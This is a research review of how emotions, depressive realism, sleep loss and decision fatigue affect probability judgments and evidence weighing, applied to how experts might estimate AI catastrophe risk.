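Wright and Bower (1992), in *Mood effects on subjective probability assessment*, compared happy and sad people with people in a neutral mood. Happy people gave higher probabilities for good events and lower ones for bad events, and sad people did the opposite. In a later version of their questionnaire, people give a percentage from 0 to 100 for the chances of seven good events, such as a person winning a lot of money in a lottery, and seven bad ones.

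Everyday moods show a similar pattern. In *Cognitive involvement in the mood response system*, 194 students reported their current mood and did a set of tasks, and their probability estimates correlated with their mood. Mood was more closely linked to the tasks among students low in neuroticism, so a generally stable temperament may not offer much protection. The study placed moods on a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant, so it could not have detected a difference between anger and fear.

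Across 23 years of research on incidental mood and estimates of health hazards and other life events, people in good moods were more optimistic and people in bad moods more pessimistic. Anger was the only unpleasant emotion linked to relative optimism.

### Anger against fear

Lerner and Keltner tested their framework in four studies in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). In one, 75 students chose between a programme for fighting a disease that had a certain result and one that was a gamble. Students prone to fear tended to avoid the gamble, while those prone to anger tended to accept it. That study measured risk preference, but the next measured estimates of likelihood. In it, 601 students judged how likely various life events were to happen to them compared with other people. The more fearful students were more pessimistic, while the angrier and the happier students were both more optimistic.

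A third study, with 118 people, compared unambiguous events with ambiguous ones, meaning those whose certainty or controllability was hard to judge. Having a heart attack was ambiguous, perhaps because it depends partly on habits and partly on luck. Having your car stolen was unambiguous, since it is clearly uncertain and mostly out of your control. Angry and fearful people differed much more over ambiguous events, which makes sense if emotions have more influence when the facts don't settle the answer. In the last study, Lerner and Keltner induced fear or anger, and the two emotions again had opposite effects. Participants' sense of control explained at least part of the difference.

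The evidence in Lerner and Keltner's article was weaker than its influence suggests. Lu and colleagues found that it had been cited almost 5,000 times by 2022 but had no published direct replication. They also noted that its p-values included 0.055 and 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. Lerner and Keltner accepted these because they used a more lenient test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

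### Americans after the September 2001 attacks

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner's group tested the framework outside the laboratory. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports a survey of a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, and *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes the procedure. In November 2001, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to an anger, fear or sadness group. Participants wrote about what made them most angry, afraid or sad about the attacks, then saw a picture and heard an audio clip that strengthened the emotion. The anger group learned of people celebrating the attacks in an Arab country, the fear group got a warning about anthrax and bioterrorism, and the sadness group heard about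 a pregnant widow whose husband had died in the World Trade Center.

Everyone then estimated the probability of eight events in the next 12 months, for themselves and for the average American. Five concerned terrorism, such as being hurt in an attack, and three were ordinary risks, such as getting the flu. The frightened participants gave higher risk estimates than the angry ones. The same pattern held for people's natural levels of fear and anger. *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (Carpenter, 2003) reports that fear also made people more pessimistic about dying from causes unrelated to terrorism.

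Women gave higher estimates than men, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of this gap. If emotions affect estimates of AI risk in the same way, two groups of experts who have read the same papers could disagree partly because one is more frightened and the other angrier.

These participants resemble AI experts in one respect that most laboratory volunteers don't. They had strong feelings about the subject and a lot of information about it, as Lerner explains in an interview reproduced in *Security Perception* (Schneier, 2008). Their emotions affected their estimates despite this knowledge, although people who follow the news know far less than experts.

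The angry participants' lower estimates were probably closer to the truth, but only because people's estimates were too high to begin with. According to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), people on average put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the next year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. Lerner called this "an overwhelming overestimation of risk".

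The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about how emotion affects probability estimates. Four of the five terrorism questions were about people's own reactions, such as travelling less or having trouble sleeping, and a frightened person may be right to expect to sleep badly. But fear also raised estimates of the chance of being hurt in an attack, as Lerner told Carnegie Mellon News in *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*. The groups' materials also differed in content. A warning about anthrax, unlike a report of a celebration, is evidence about the risk of terrorism, so some of the difference between the groups may have been a response to that evidence.

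The researchers also had no group in a neutral mood, so we can't tell whether anger lowered estimates or fear raised them. In *Bush v. Bin Laden*, Mandel and Vartanian (2010) added a neutral group to a similar experiment. They showed 120 students in Toronto a frightening film clip, an infuriating one or one of abstract shapes, then asked how much of a threat either Osama bin Laden or George W. Bush posed. The clips produced strong emotions (on a scale from 0 to 8, fear averaged 4.6 after the frightening clip and 0.8 after the shapes), but the three groups' threat ratings did not reliably differ.

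Students who felt worse, whatever the particular emotion, saw more threat. They also felt more negative about the man, which explained the link between their mood and the threat they saw. Mandel and Vartanian's result therefore fits the valence account better, but with only about 40 students per clip, they could easily have missed a small effect of fear or anger. They suggest that the difference in the 2001 experiment may have come mainly from fear. They cite a study in which fear was associated with higher estimates of the risk of death from terrorism and natural disasters, while anger was unrelated to those estimates.

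### The replication

Lu and colleagues repeated the first three of Lerner and Keltner's studies as a single online survey of 780 Americans. It was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data. Participants answered questionnaires about how prone they were to anger, fear, happiness and hope. They then rated how likely they were to experience each of 23 events, compared with other online workers of the same age and sex, from −4 (very much less likely) to 4 (very much more likely). The researchers reversed the ratings of bad events, so that a higher score always meant more optimism.

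The correlations between each emotion and optimism were as follows:

| | All events | Good events | Bad events | Ambiguous events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.15 | 0.06 | −0.28 | −0.05 |
| Fear | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.36 | −0.33 |
| Happiness | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Hope | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

In the top row, angrier people were less optimistic overall, and clearly so about bad events. (The values of 0.06 and −0.05 could be due to chance.) But people prone to anger also tend to be fearful and unhappy, and these traits go with pessimism. When Lu and colleagues compared people with equal levels of fear and happiness, each extra point on the four-point anger scale went with 0.22 points more optimism overall, as the framework predicts. The prediction also held for good events and ambiguous ones, but not for bad events, where an extra point of anger still went with 0.20 points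 *less* optimism.

An AI catastrophe is a bad event, and it also seems ambiguous in Lerner and Keltner's sense, because experts disagree about how certain it is and whether anyone could prevent it. In the replication, anger went with pessimism about bad events but optimism about ambiguous ones, so its results appear to imply opposite predictions for an AI catastrophe. Lu and colleagues don't report a separate result for events that are both bad and ambiguous.

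Four of the seven ambiguous events were good, such as marrying someone wealthy, and three were bad. Anger went with much more optimism about good events (0.68 points), so the four good ones may explain some of the optimism about ambiguous events. If ambiguity made no difference, four good events and three bad ones would give about 0.30. The actual figure was 0.51, so ambiguity may matter too. But when Lu and colleagues reclassified the events using their own participants' ratings, six of the seven ambiguous events were good, and the figure rose to 0.63. The result for bad events is probably a better guide to how anger relates to estimates of AI catastrophe.

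The study by Lu and colleagues is still an imperfect guide. It measured lasting traits and did not make anyone angry, so the correlations can't show that anger caused the pessimism. People who have had a lot of bad luck may be both angrier and right to expect more of it. Participants also compared themselves with their peers, so an optimistic rating may have meant they thought they were luckier or more capable than other people, a kind of optimism that hardly applies to human extinction.

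Lu and colleagues also repeated the disease problem. People prone to anger were more willing to gamble, but fear made no detectable difference. This agrees with *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty*, a meta-analysis of 28 experiments. Across them, anger made people more willing to take risky or uncertain options, while sadness, fear and positive emotions had no clear effect. Wake and colleagues found a link between fear and risky choices, but they also counted studies that compared anxious people with calm ones. An angry expert might therefore be more willing to gamble on a risky AI policy without thinking a catastrophe any less likely.

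### Whether depressed people judge more accurately

Depressed people tend to expect bad events, as Butler and Mathews' patients did. But the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson proposed that depressed people are realistic and everyone else is too optimistic. If this *depressive realism* extended to forecasts, we might have reason to trust a depressed expert more than a cheerful one.

The idea comes from experiments in which people choose whether to press a button, see whether a light comes on, and rate how much control they had over the light. When the button did nothing, people without depression tended to think they had some control, and depressed people were more accurate. *Illusions of causality* states that researchers have replicated the effect under many conditions, but *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* states that it doesn't always replicate.

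Both works suggest that depressed people do better in these experiments because they are less active. When the light comes on often, someone who also presses the button often will see the two coincide many times and may conclude that the button controls the light. Depressed people press the button less, so they see fewer coincidences. Being less active gives them no advantage in a survey about AI.

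*Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* reports that Msetfi and colleagues found the effect only when the light came on often and the gaps between trials were long. During the gaps, people can't press the button and the light never comes on. Suppose the light comes on in 15 of 20 trials when someone presses the button and in 15 of 20 when she doesn't, so the button has no effect. If she also counts 20 gaps as times she didn't press, the light came on in only 15 of those 40 times, and pressing seems to double the chance of light from 37.5% to 75%. By this count, the people without depression were right to think they had some control, and the depressed people had ignored part of the evidence.

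*Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* also reports a negative result. The patients had more symptoms of depression than the healthy participants, but when the outcome was frequent, both groups overestimated their control over it by about the same amount. This is not a direct test of people with depression, because the patients' main diagnosis was obsessive-compulsive disorder.

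Even if depressive realism is real, we may learn little about forecasting from it. *Dysphoric Mood States are Related to Sensitivity to Temporal Changes in Contingency* notes that the strongest evidence for it comes from tasks like the one with the button and the light. Knowing that you don't control a light is a different skill from estimating the probability of a catastrophe decades away. Hobbs and colleagues' finding that depressed people don't favour good news over bad is more relevant, but treating new evidence fairly doesn't by itself correct an estimate that started too high.

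### A despondent, angry or hopeful expert

The easiest case to predict is an expert in low spirits, who will probably give a somewhat higher probability of an AI catastrophe than she would on a good day. A cheerful expert will probably give a somewhat lower one. Both accounts predict this, and most of the experiments on mood agree, though none of them involved AI experts. The correlation of 0.38 between happiness and optimism about bad events probably overstates the effect, because it reflects lasting differences between people as well as any influence of mood.

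The effect of anger may depend on what the expert is angry about, as it did in Ferrer and Ellis's meta-analysis. A researcher angry that a company released a dangerous model without testing it might raise her estimate of AI risk, while one angry with her landlord might lower it. The 2001 experiment seems to conflict with this, because participants who were angry about terrorism gave lower estimates of terrorism risk than frightened participants did. But the experiment had no neutral group, so we can't rule out that anger also raised estimates, only by less than fear did. An angry expert will therefore probably give a lower estimate than she would if she were frightened, but we don't know whether it will be lower than the one she would give when calm.

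Hope is the other emotion on which the two accounts disagree. According to the appraisal-tendency framework, hopeful people feel unsure and not in control, so they should be pessimistic about ambiguous events. In the replication they were optimistic (a correlation of 0.43), as the valence account predicts. This may not be a fair test, because the questionnaire measured hope as confidence in finding ways to reach one's goals, which sounds more like feeling in control. Hopeful people were also more optimistic about bad events, but this link disappeared when Lu and colleagues compared people with equal levels of happiness, fear and anger. If hope lowers an expert's estimate of AI catastrophe, that may be only because hopeful people tend to be happier.

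## What do lost sleep and mental fatigue do to the weighing of evidence?

Fear and sadness tend to raise estimates of bad events, whereas sleep loss seems to make people respond less to new evidence. A sleep-deprived expert would then change her estimate of AI risk less after reading the news than a rested one would. But the experiments conflict on which kinds of sleep loss have this effect, and their participants made choices instead of stating probabilities. Mental fatigue in people who have slept well is a separate question. A large test of it with Swedish nurses found no effect on their judgments.

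### Two cages of coloured balls

In 1980, the economist David Grether published a task that shows how people combine what they already know with what they have just seen. Dickinson and Drummond used it to study sleep loss in *The Effects of Total Sleep Deprivation on Bayesian Updating*. An experimenter puts six balls in each of two bingo cages. Cage A has four green balls and two red ones, and Cage B has three of each. The roll of a die decides which cage the experimenter uses. The participant doesn't see the die, but she knows, for example, that a 1 or a 2 means Cage A. The experimenter then draws a ball from the chosen cage six times, showing it to her and putting it back each time. She gets $12 if she names the right cage and $2 if she doesn't.

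Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine the two pieces of information. On the log-odds scale it is a simple sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of Cage A before the draws, and the posterior odds are the odds after them. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this sample from Cage A divided by the probability of getting it from Cage B.

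Suppose the die gives Cage A a one-in-three chance, and the sample has four green balls and two red ones. This sample is 1.4 times more likely to come from Cage A than from Cage B, which raises the odds of Cage A from 0.5 to 0.7, or a probability of 41%. Cage B is still the better guess, but many people choose Cage A because the sample looks exactly like it. In close cases where the sample resembled the less likely cage, rested participants chose the more likely one only 58% of the time.

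To find out how much weight people give to each piece of information, researchers add two numbers to the formula:

log posterior odds = *a* × log prior odds + *b* × log likelihood ratio

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has *a* = *b* = 1. Someone with *b* above 1 overreacts to the sample, and someone with *b* below 1 underreacts.

Choices alone don't reveal the exact values of *a* and *b*, because a choice shows only which cage a person thinks is more likely. Someone who gave both pieces of information half their proper weight would make the same choices as someone who weighed them correctly. People's choices are also partly random, and more randomness shrinks both estimated weights by the same proportion. The ratio of *b* to *a* is therefore more informative than either weight alone.

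### A night without sleep

Twenty-four adults did this task twice during a stay in a sleep laboratory in San Diego, once when rested and once after 22 to 24 hours awake. They made six choices each time. From these choices, Dickinson and Drummond estimated the following weights:

| | Weight on prior odds (*a*) | Weight on evidence (*b*) | Ratio of *b* to *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 1.46 | 2.20 | 1.5 |
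| After a night awake | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.0 |

When rested, participants gave the sample about one and a half times as much weight as the prior odds, so they overreacted to it. After a night awake, they gave the two about equal weight, as Bayes' rule requires. Both weights fell, but only the fall for the sample was statistically reliable, and the fall for the prior odds could have been chance. Seeing three green balls instead of two made participants about 57 percentage points more likely to choose Cage A when rested, but only about 25 points more likely after a night awake.

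Participants named the right cage 67–68% of the time in both conditions. Sleep loss may have done no harm because it reduced an overreaction. The task is also too crude to detect some kinds of harm. A participant whose confidence in Cage A falls from 80% to 60% still chooses Cage A, but the same fall would be visible in an expert's risk estimate.

Everyone did the task rested first, so practice could have caused the change. Dickinson and Drummond therefore tested a few people who slept normally before both sessions and found no such change in the weight these people gave the evidence. The experiment was small. Even the finding that rested participants overreacted was borderline (p = 0.06), although Grether had found the same overreaction in most of his groups.

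### Short nights

Few experts answer a survey after 23 hours awake, but a week of short nights is common and may be just as harmful. In an experiment that Dickinson and Drummond cite, people who slept four or six hours a night for about a week did as badly on some mental tests as people who had gone one or two nights without sleep. They also felt less sleepy than those who had not slept, so they may not have realized how impaired they were.

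Dickinson, Drummond and Dyche (2014), in *Voluntary sleep choice and its effects on Bayesian decisions*, studied people who slept little by choice. Students and air force cadets wore wrist monitors for a week and then did a computer version of Grether's task. The researchers compared about 100 people who averaged either under six hours of sleep a night or over seven. On easy trials, where Bayes' rule gave one answer a probability of at least 80%, sleep made no difference to how people weighed the information. On harder trials, short sleepers gave relatively less weight to the evidence and more to the prior odds, except among male cadets.

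Rested students overreacted to the evidence on hard trials, as the San Diego participants had. Rested cadets did not, so the short-sleeping female cadets probably gave the evidence too little weight. But because people chose how long they slept, something else about short sleepers, such as a heavier workload, could explain the difference.

In *Bayesian versus Heuristic-Based Choice under Sleep Restriction and Suboptimal Times of Day*, Dickinson and McElroy (2017) avoided this problem by telling people how long to sleep. Their 119 participants slept five to six hours a night for one week and eight to nine hours for another, in varying order. The researchers also randomly assigned morning people and evening people to early-morning or late-night sessions, so about half did the task at a time of day that didn't suit them (circadian mismatch).

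Their task differed from Grether's. A coin toss selects one of two rows, each with a left and a right box of black and white balls, and the participant doesn't know which. She sees a ball drawn from one box in that row, then picks either box in the row for a second draw and wins $10 if that ball is black. On easy trials, the tempting strategy of staying with the same box after a black ball and switching after a white one agrees with Bayes' rule. On hard trials it gives the wrong answer, because a black ball from the left box suggests a row in which the right box is even more likely to give a black ball.

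After the week of short nights, participants got about one fewer hard trial right out of 20 (the overall average was 13) and followed the tempting rule more often. Their accuracy on easy trials did not reliably change. Circadian mismatch made people sleepier but not less accurate.

This error differs slightly from under-reacting to evidence. A participant who stays with the left box after drawing a black ball has responded to how welcome the draw was instead of what it revealed about the row. By analogy, a tired expert might feel reassured when an AI model passes a safety test, without asking whether a dangerous model would have passed it too.

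### Where the results conflict

*Sleep restriction alters the integration of multiple information sources in probabilistic decision-making* (Lim, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison of short nights with no sleep. It reports two experiments that used the same kind of task as Grether's. In the first, participants relied less on both the prior odds and the evidence after several short nights, but total sleep deprivation made no significant difference. In the second, which tested only short nights, participants relied less on the evidence, especially in morning sessions. Accuracy did not fall in either experiment.

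| Study | Sleep loss | Use of information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickinson and Drummond | 22–24 hours awake | Less weight on evidence | Unchanged |
| Dickinson and colleagues | Under 6 hours a night by choice | Relatively less weight on evidence in hard trials | Mostly unchanged |
| Dickinson and McElroy | A week of 5–6 hours a night | More use of a simple rule | Lower in hard trials |
| Lim and colleagues, first experiment | Several short nights | Less reliance on both sources | Unchanged |
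| Lim and colleagues, first experiment | Total deprivation | No significant change | Unchanged |
| Lim and colleagues, second experiment | Several short nights | Less reliance on evidence | Unchanged |

The studies conflict on two points. In the San Diego study, a night without sleep reduced the weight people gave to the evidence, but in the 2024 experiment it had no significant effect. After short nights, people relied less on both sources in one of the 2024 experiments, but less only on the evidence in the other.

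The first conflict may not be real, because a small study can easily miss a modest effect. If it is real, it is puzzling, since we would expect a whole night without sleep to do at least as much harm as several short ones. The harm from short nights may build up over a week until it exceeds the harm from one sleepless night. Time of day may also matter, since the effect was stronger in the morning sessions.

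The second conflict could arise because short nights make people choose more randomly, which would lower both estimated weights even if their beliefs had not changed. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* (Lim, Bennett and Drummond, 2025) provides some evidence that short nights have this effect. Its 36 participants spent nine hours in bed each night for one week and five hours for another. After each week, they played a game in which one of two islands gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, with a 10% chance on every turn that the islands would swap reward rates. After the week of short nights, participants' choices were more random and more strongly influenced by rewards, though no less accurate overall.

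The effect of rewards suggests that tired people don't respond less to everything. Lim, Bennett and Drummond also describe an earlier study in which two nights of four hours in bed made people less sensitive to negative feedback. If tired people treated reports about AI in the same way, they would give too much weight to good news. The comparison is loose, though, because reading a reassuring report about AI is different from winning a reward in a game.

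In the studies that used cages or boxes with known odds, whenever sleep loss reliably changed how much weight people gave the evidence, they gave it less. However, David Dickinson or Sean Drummond worked on every one of these studies, and no independent team has yet repeated the result. *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* (Mullette-Gillman, Kurnianingsih and Liu, 2015) is the closest thing to outside support. It found that a night without sleep changed which information people relied on when choosing between gambles.

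Tired people may also have less evidence to weigh. *The Relationship Between Sleep Loss and Decision Making* (Lim, 2025) reports that people short of sleep were less likely to seek more information, even when it could have improved their judgment. A tired researcher may therefore read fewer papers, though anxiety may have the opposite effect.

### From weights to forecasts

Suppose a forecaster puts some AI risk at 10%, then reads a report that is four times as likely to appear if the risk is real as if it isn't. Her prior odds are 1 to 9, or −2.20 in log-odds. If she follows Bayes' rule, she adds the natural log of 4, which is 1.39, and gets −0.81, or 31%. If she gives the report half its proper weight, she adds only 0.69 and gets −1.50, or 18%.

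Now suppose the report is reassuring, and four times likelier to appear if the risk is *not* real. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should fall from 10% to 2.7%, but with *b* = 0.5 it falls only to 5.3%. So a forecaster who gives evidence too little weight under-reacts to both good and bad news, and isn't consistently too pessimistic. Her estimates would be too low in a year of mostly alarming news and too high in a reassuring year. Timeline estimates should work the same way. A tired expert would shorten hers too little after an impressive new model and lengthen it too little after a disappointing one.

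The case is different if lack of sleep really reduces the weight on both sources, as one reading of the first 2024 experiment suggests:

| Weights | After a worrying report | After a reassuring report |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | 31% | 2.7% |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 | 18% | 5.3% |
| *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5 | 40% | 14% |

Halving both weights pulls every estimate towards 50%. If a risk deserves a low probability, this raises her estimate whichever report she reads. This seems less likely to happen to an expert than to someone looking at a die, because an expert who has worked on a question for years can remember her old estimate instead of working it out again. But someone who is exhausted and answering an unfamiliar question about AI could still drift towards 50%.

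These halved weights are only examples. In the San Diego study, the ratio of *b* to *a* fell by about a third, from a level that was too high. Applied to the worrying report with *a* kept at 1, those ratios give 47% for the rested forecaster and 32% for the sleepless one, while the correct answer is 31%. Sleep loss would then improve the forecast. Whether it would improve an AI expert's forecast depends on whether she overreacts to new evidence when rested, and nobody has measured that.

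Researchers could directly test how sleep loss affects stated probabilities. To compare people on different diets, Dickinson and Garbuio (2021), in *The Influence of Dietary Patterns on Outcomes in a Bayesian Choice Task*, used a version of Grether's task in which people gave the "chances out of 100" for one of the boxes. The same version could be used to compare people with different amounts of sleep. Unlike a version that records only choices, it would show, for instance, whether tired people's answers move towards 50% or towards the prior odds.

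### Taking gambles when tired

Much of the research on sleep and risk concerns gambles, so it measures risk preference. In *Sex moderates the effects of total sleep deprivation and sleep restriction*, Lim, Boardman and colleagues (2022) asked 47 adults to choose between pairs of lotteries. In each lottery, red, blue and yellow chips were equally likely, and each colour had a cash value. Participants didn't have to estimate any probabilities, so any effect of sleep loss had to come from how they felt about the possible wins and losses.

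In one experiment, women but not men chose the safer lottery more often when the amounts were gains, after either a night without sleep or four nights of four hours in bed. When the amounts were losses, men chose the riskier lottery more often after a night without sleep, while women's choices did not reliably change. The tired participants did the task about two hours earlier in the day than the rested ones, which could explain part of the difference.

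Other experiments had different results. In one that Lim and colleagues cite, a night without sleep made people less cautious about gains and less daring about losses, so they were closer to indifferent to risk in both cases. *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback* reports on 25 people who spent two nights with four hours in bed. They took the gamble 37% of the time, compared with 40% after normal sleep, a difference that could easily be chance. Mullette-Gillman and colleagues found no change in people's attitudes to risk, uncertainty or losses after a night awake.

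We therefore can't predict whether an exhausted expert would favour bolder or more cautious AI policies.

### The route through mood

Sleep loss may also affect estimates indirectly by making people more anxious or less cheerful. *The new science of sleep* cites two meta-analyses of sleep loss and mood. Sleep loss raised anxiety by 0.39 standard deviations and negative mood by 0.45. It lowered positive mood by 0.94, about twice as much.

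By a rough calculation, the anxiety caused by lost sleep might raise risk estimates only slightly. The meta-analysis by Wake and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between fear and likelihood estimates. If that correlation entirely reflects an effect of fear on estimates, a rise of 0.39 standard deviations in anxiety would raise estimates by about 0.07 standard deviations (0.39 × 0.17). A randomly chosen tired person would then give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen rested person about 52% of the time.

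A tired expert's estimate might rise more because she has lost her usual good mood than because she is frightened. The replication of Lerner and Keltner's studies found a correlation of 0.38 between happiness and optimism about bad events. The same calculation then gives 0.94 × 0.38, or about 0.36 standard deviations. This is probably far too high, since the correlation reflects lasting differences between people.

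Milder sleep loss has similar effects. In *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity*, young adults slept one and a half to two hours less than usual for one to three nights at home. Their positive mood fell, but negative mood did not change. *Contrasting Effects of Sleep Restriction, Total Sleep Deprivation, and Sleep Timing* reports that six hours in bed a night reduced some positive moods, especially attentiveness, and increased hostility. Fearfulness changed only when people who were already short of sleep had to stay awake much longer.

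Bad sleep could therefore affect an expert's estimate in two ways. Her low mood would raise it a little, and her weaker response to evidence would keep it near its old value. These effects would partly cancel out after alarming news, but after reassuring news both would leave her estimate too high. No experiment has measured the two effects together.

### Judges before lunch

People who have slept well can also become mentally tired from hard work. The best-known evidence that this affects experts' decisions comes from Israeli parole hearings. In 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported on more than 1,000 rulings. Judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session. That figure fell almost to zero by the end of the session, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Danziger's group suggested that judges who had made many decisions chose the easiest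 option, leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged.

This explanation holds only if the cases heard before a break were no weaker than those heard after it. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and they were less likely to get parole at any time of day. Andreas Glöckner later showed with simulations that time management could also produce part of the pattern. Favourable rulings took longer, so judges who avoided starting a long case just before a break would have made mostly unfavourable rulings then.

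Neither objection proves that tiredness had no effect, but an effect of that size is hard to believe. If two hours of work cut the chance of parole from 65% to almost nothing, we would expect to see equally large changes in other experts every day. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, mention an unpublished study that found a similar but weaker pattern. Later research on courts has found evidence both for and against the effect.

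### Does mental effort use something up?

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions wears people down. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* traces it to the psychologist Roy Baumeister's theory that self-control depends on a limited mental resource, so that resisting one temptation or making one hard choice leaves less for the next. Psychologists call the resulting state ego depletion.

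Dozens of small experiments seemed to confirm the theory, but large replications did not. In a 2016 replication, 23 laboratories gave more than 2,000 people either a demanding task or an easy one, then tested their self-control. The two groups differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A second project, published in 2021, tested about 3,500 people in 36 laboratories and found a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. If depletion exists, its effect after a few minutes of effort is very small.

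These experiments remove the main theoretical reason for expecting a tired judge to decide differently, so the case for decision fatigue has to depend on what researchers observe in real workplaces. The experiments tested self-control rather than the weighing of evidence, though, and they don't rule out fatigue after a whole day's work.

*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them about healthcare. Doctors prescribe more antibiotics and opioid painkillers later in the day, which may be because a prescription ends the appointment quickly or because different patients come at that time. Another weakness, according to Andersson and colleagues, is that researchers rarely said in advance what fatigue should do, so they could interpret almost any change over a working day as a sign of it.

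### The nurses

Andersson and colleagues tried to fix both problems with data from a Swedish telephone service on which nurses decide how urgently callers need care. They registered their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data. The data covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses, who rated each case on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately". Calls reached the nurses in a nearly random order, so tired and rested nurses working at the same time of day got similar callers on average.

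The researchers predicted that tired nurses would more often give the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint. They reasoned that listening and asking questions takes effort, so a tired nurse would gather less information about the caller and rely more on what such callers are usually like. In terms of Grether's task, she would give less weight to the sample and more to the prior odds. The researchers also predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings, because sending someone to a doctor is the safe choice when you don't want to inquire further.

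They tested both predictions in two ways. They compared nurses whose shifts overlapped in the early afternoon, when one group had been working for 6.5 hours on average and the other for about half an hour. They also compared calls just before a break with calls just after it, using only breaks where the nurse had taken at least five calls in quick succession on either side.

None of the four tests showed the predicted effect. Andersson and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule when comparing two hypotheses. In every test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. The researchers had also calculated that they had enough data to very probably detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

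An earlier set of calls to the same service shows how other studies could have gone wrong. When the researchers simply compared times of day in that set, they found a pattern that looked like decision fatigue. But the mix of callers also changes over the day, and the pattern did not show up in the fairer comparisons.

This is good evidence against a general effect of mental fatigue on expert judgment. It is also the closest fatigue research comes to testing how experts estimate risk, since the urgency rating depends partly on how likely the nurse thinks it is that something is seriously wrong. Still, the researchers did not measure how tired the nurses felt, and a typical call lasted under seven minutes. Judging a caller's chest pain is also a practised skill with clear guidelines, so tiredness may impair it less than it impairs reasoning about an unprecedented technology.

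So an expert who fills in a long survey about AI at the end of a working day may give much the same answers as she would have in the morning. There is more reason to worry about her answers if she also slept badly all week. The nurses' results may not hold for every kind of forecast, however, because some studies have found that stock analysts' forecasts become less accurate over the day.

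## Are professional forecasters affected too?

Tiredness and gloomy surroundings seem to affect professional forecasters, though usually by small amounts. Stock analysts forecast lower company profits after visiting a company on a smoggy day, in dull weather, and after a hurricane or terrorist attack near their office. When they make many forecasts in one day, the later ones are slightly less accurate. Mood probably explains only some of these effects. Because analysts tend to be too optimistic, a gloomier forecast is sometimes more accurate.

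Most participants in the experiments above were students, patients or online volunteers, with little practice at the task and little to lose by doing it badly. Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues (2018), in *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts*, give several reasons why professionals might do better. Practice may have built their mental stamina or given them intuitions that work with little effort, and their employers may check their work.

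### Forecasts with a date and a score

Stock analysts at brokerage firms publish forecasts of companies' earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares). Each forecast is dated, and anyone can calculate its error once the company reports its results. Several analysts usually follow the same company, so researchers can compare an analyst who had a bad day with others forecasting the same number.

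Researchers can score these forecasts for bias and for error. The economist Matilde Faralli, who studies how extreme weather affects analysts, defines forecast bias as the gap between actual and forecast earnings, divided by the share price. Forecast error is the size of that gap, regardless of direction. A change in mood could therefore alter bias without increasing error. Suppose a company is going to earn $2.00 a share, and an analyst in a good mood would forecast $2.10. If rain lowers her mood and she forecasts $2.04 instead, her forecast is more pessimistic and more accurate.

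The researchers mostly inferred analysts' mood or tiredness from circumstances such as the weather or the number of forecasts an analyst had already made. Each result could therefore reflect something else that those circumstances changed.

### Many forecasts in one day

Hirshleifer and colleagues studied 386,924 forecasts of annual earnings that analysts issued during working hours between 2002 and 2015. They compared the error of each forecast with the median error of all analysts who followed the same company within the same 90 days, and expressed the difference in standard deviations. A higher score means a more accurate forecast. They also recorded how often analysts moved towards the consensus and how often they simply reissued their previous forecast:

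| Forecast of the day | Relative accuracy | Moved towards consensus | Reissued previous forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 28% | 57% |
| Second | 0.39 | 30% | 64% |
| Third | 0.24 | 32% | 74% |
| Fourth | 0.19 | 35% | 82% |
| Fifth or later | 0.11 | 38% | 90% |

The table makes tiredness look more harmful than it probably is. Analysts who often issue five forecasts in a day may be less accurate in general, or may issue that many on days when accuracy is harder. Hirshleifer and colleagues therefore compared forecasts by the same analyst on the same day, which was possible on the 14% of forecasting days when an analyst issued more than one. Accuracy still fell by 0.067 standard deviations for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the forecast's place in the day's sequence. With natural logarithms, the second forecast of the day is about 0.05 standard deviations less accurate than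 the first, and the fifth is about 0.11 less accurate, which is under a third of the fall in the table.

As the day went on, analysts also moved towards the consensus and reissued old forecasts more often. They may have rounded their figures more often too, but that result is less robust. The first two habits resemble the results of some sleep-restriction experiments, in which tired people gave less weight to new evidence. An AI expert who behaved like this at the end of a long questionnaire would repeat her estimate from last year or give one close to the published median.

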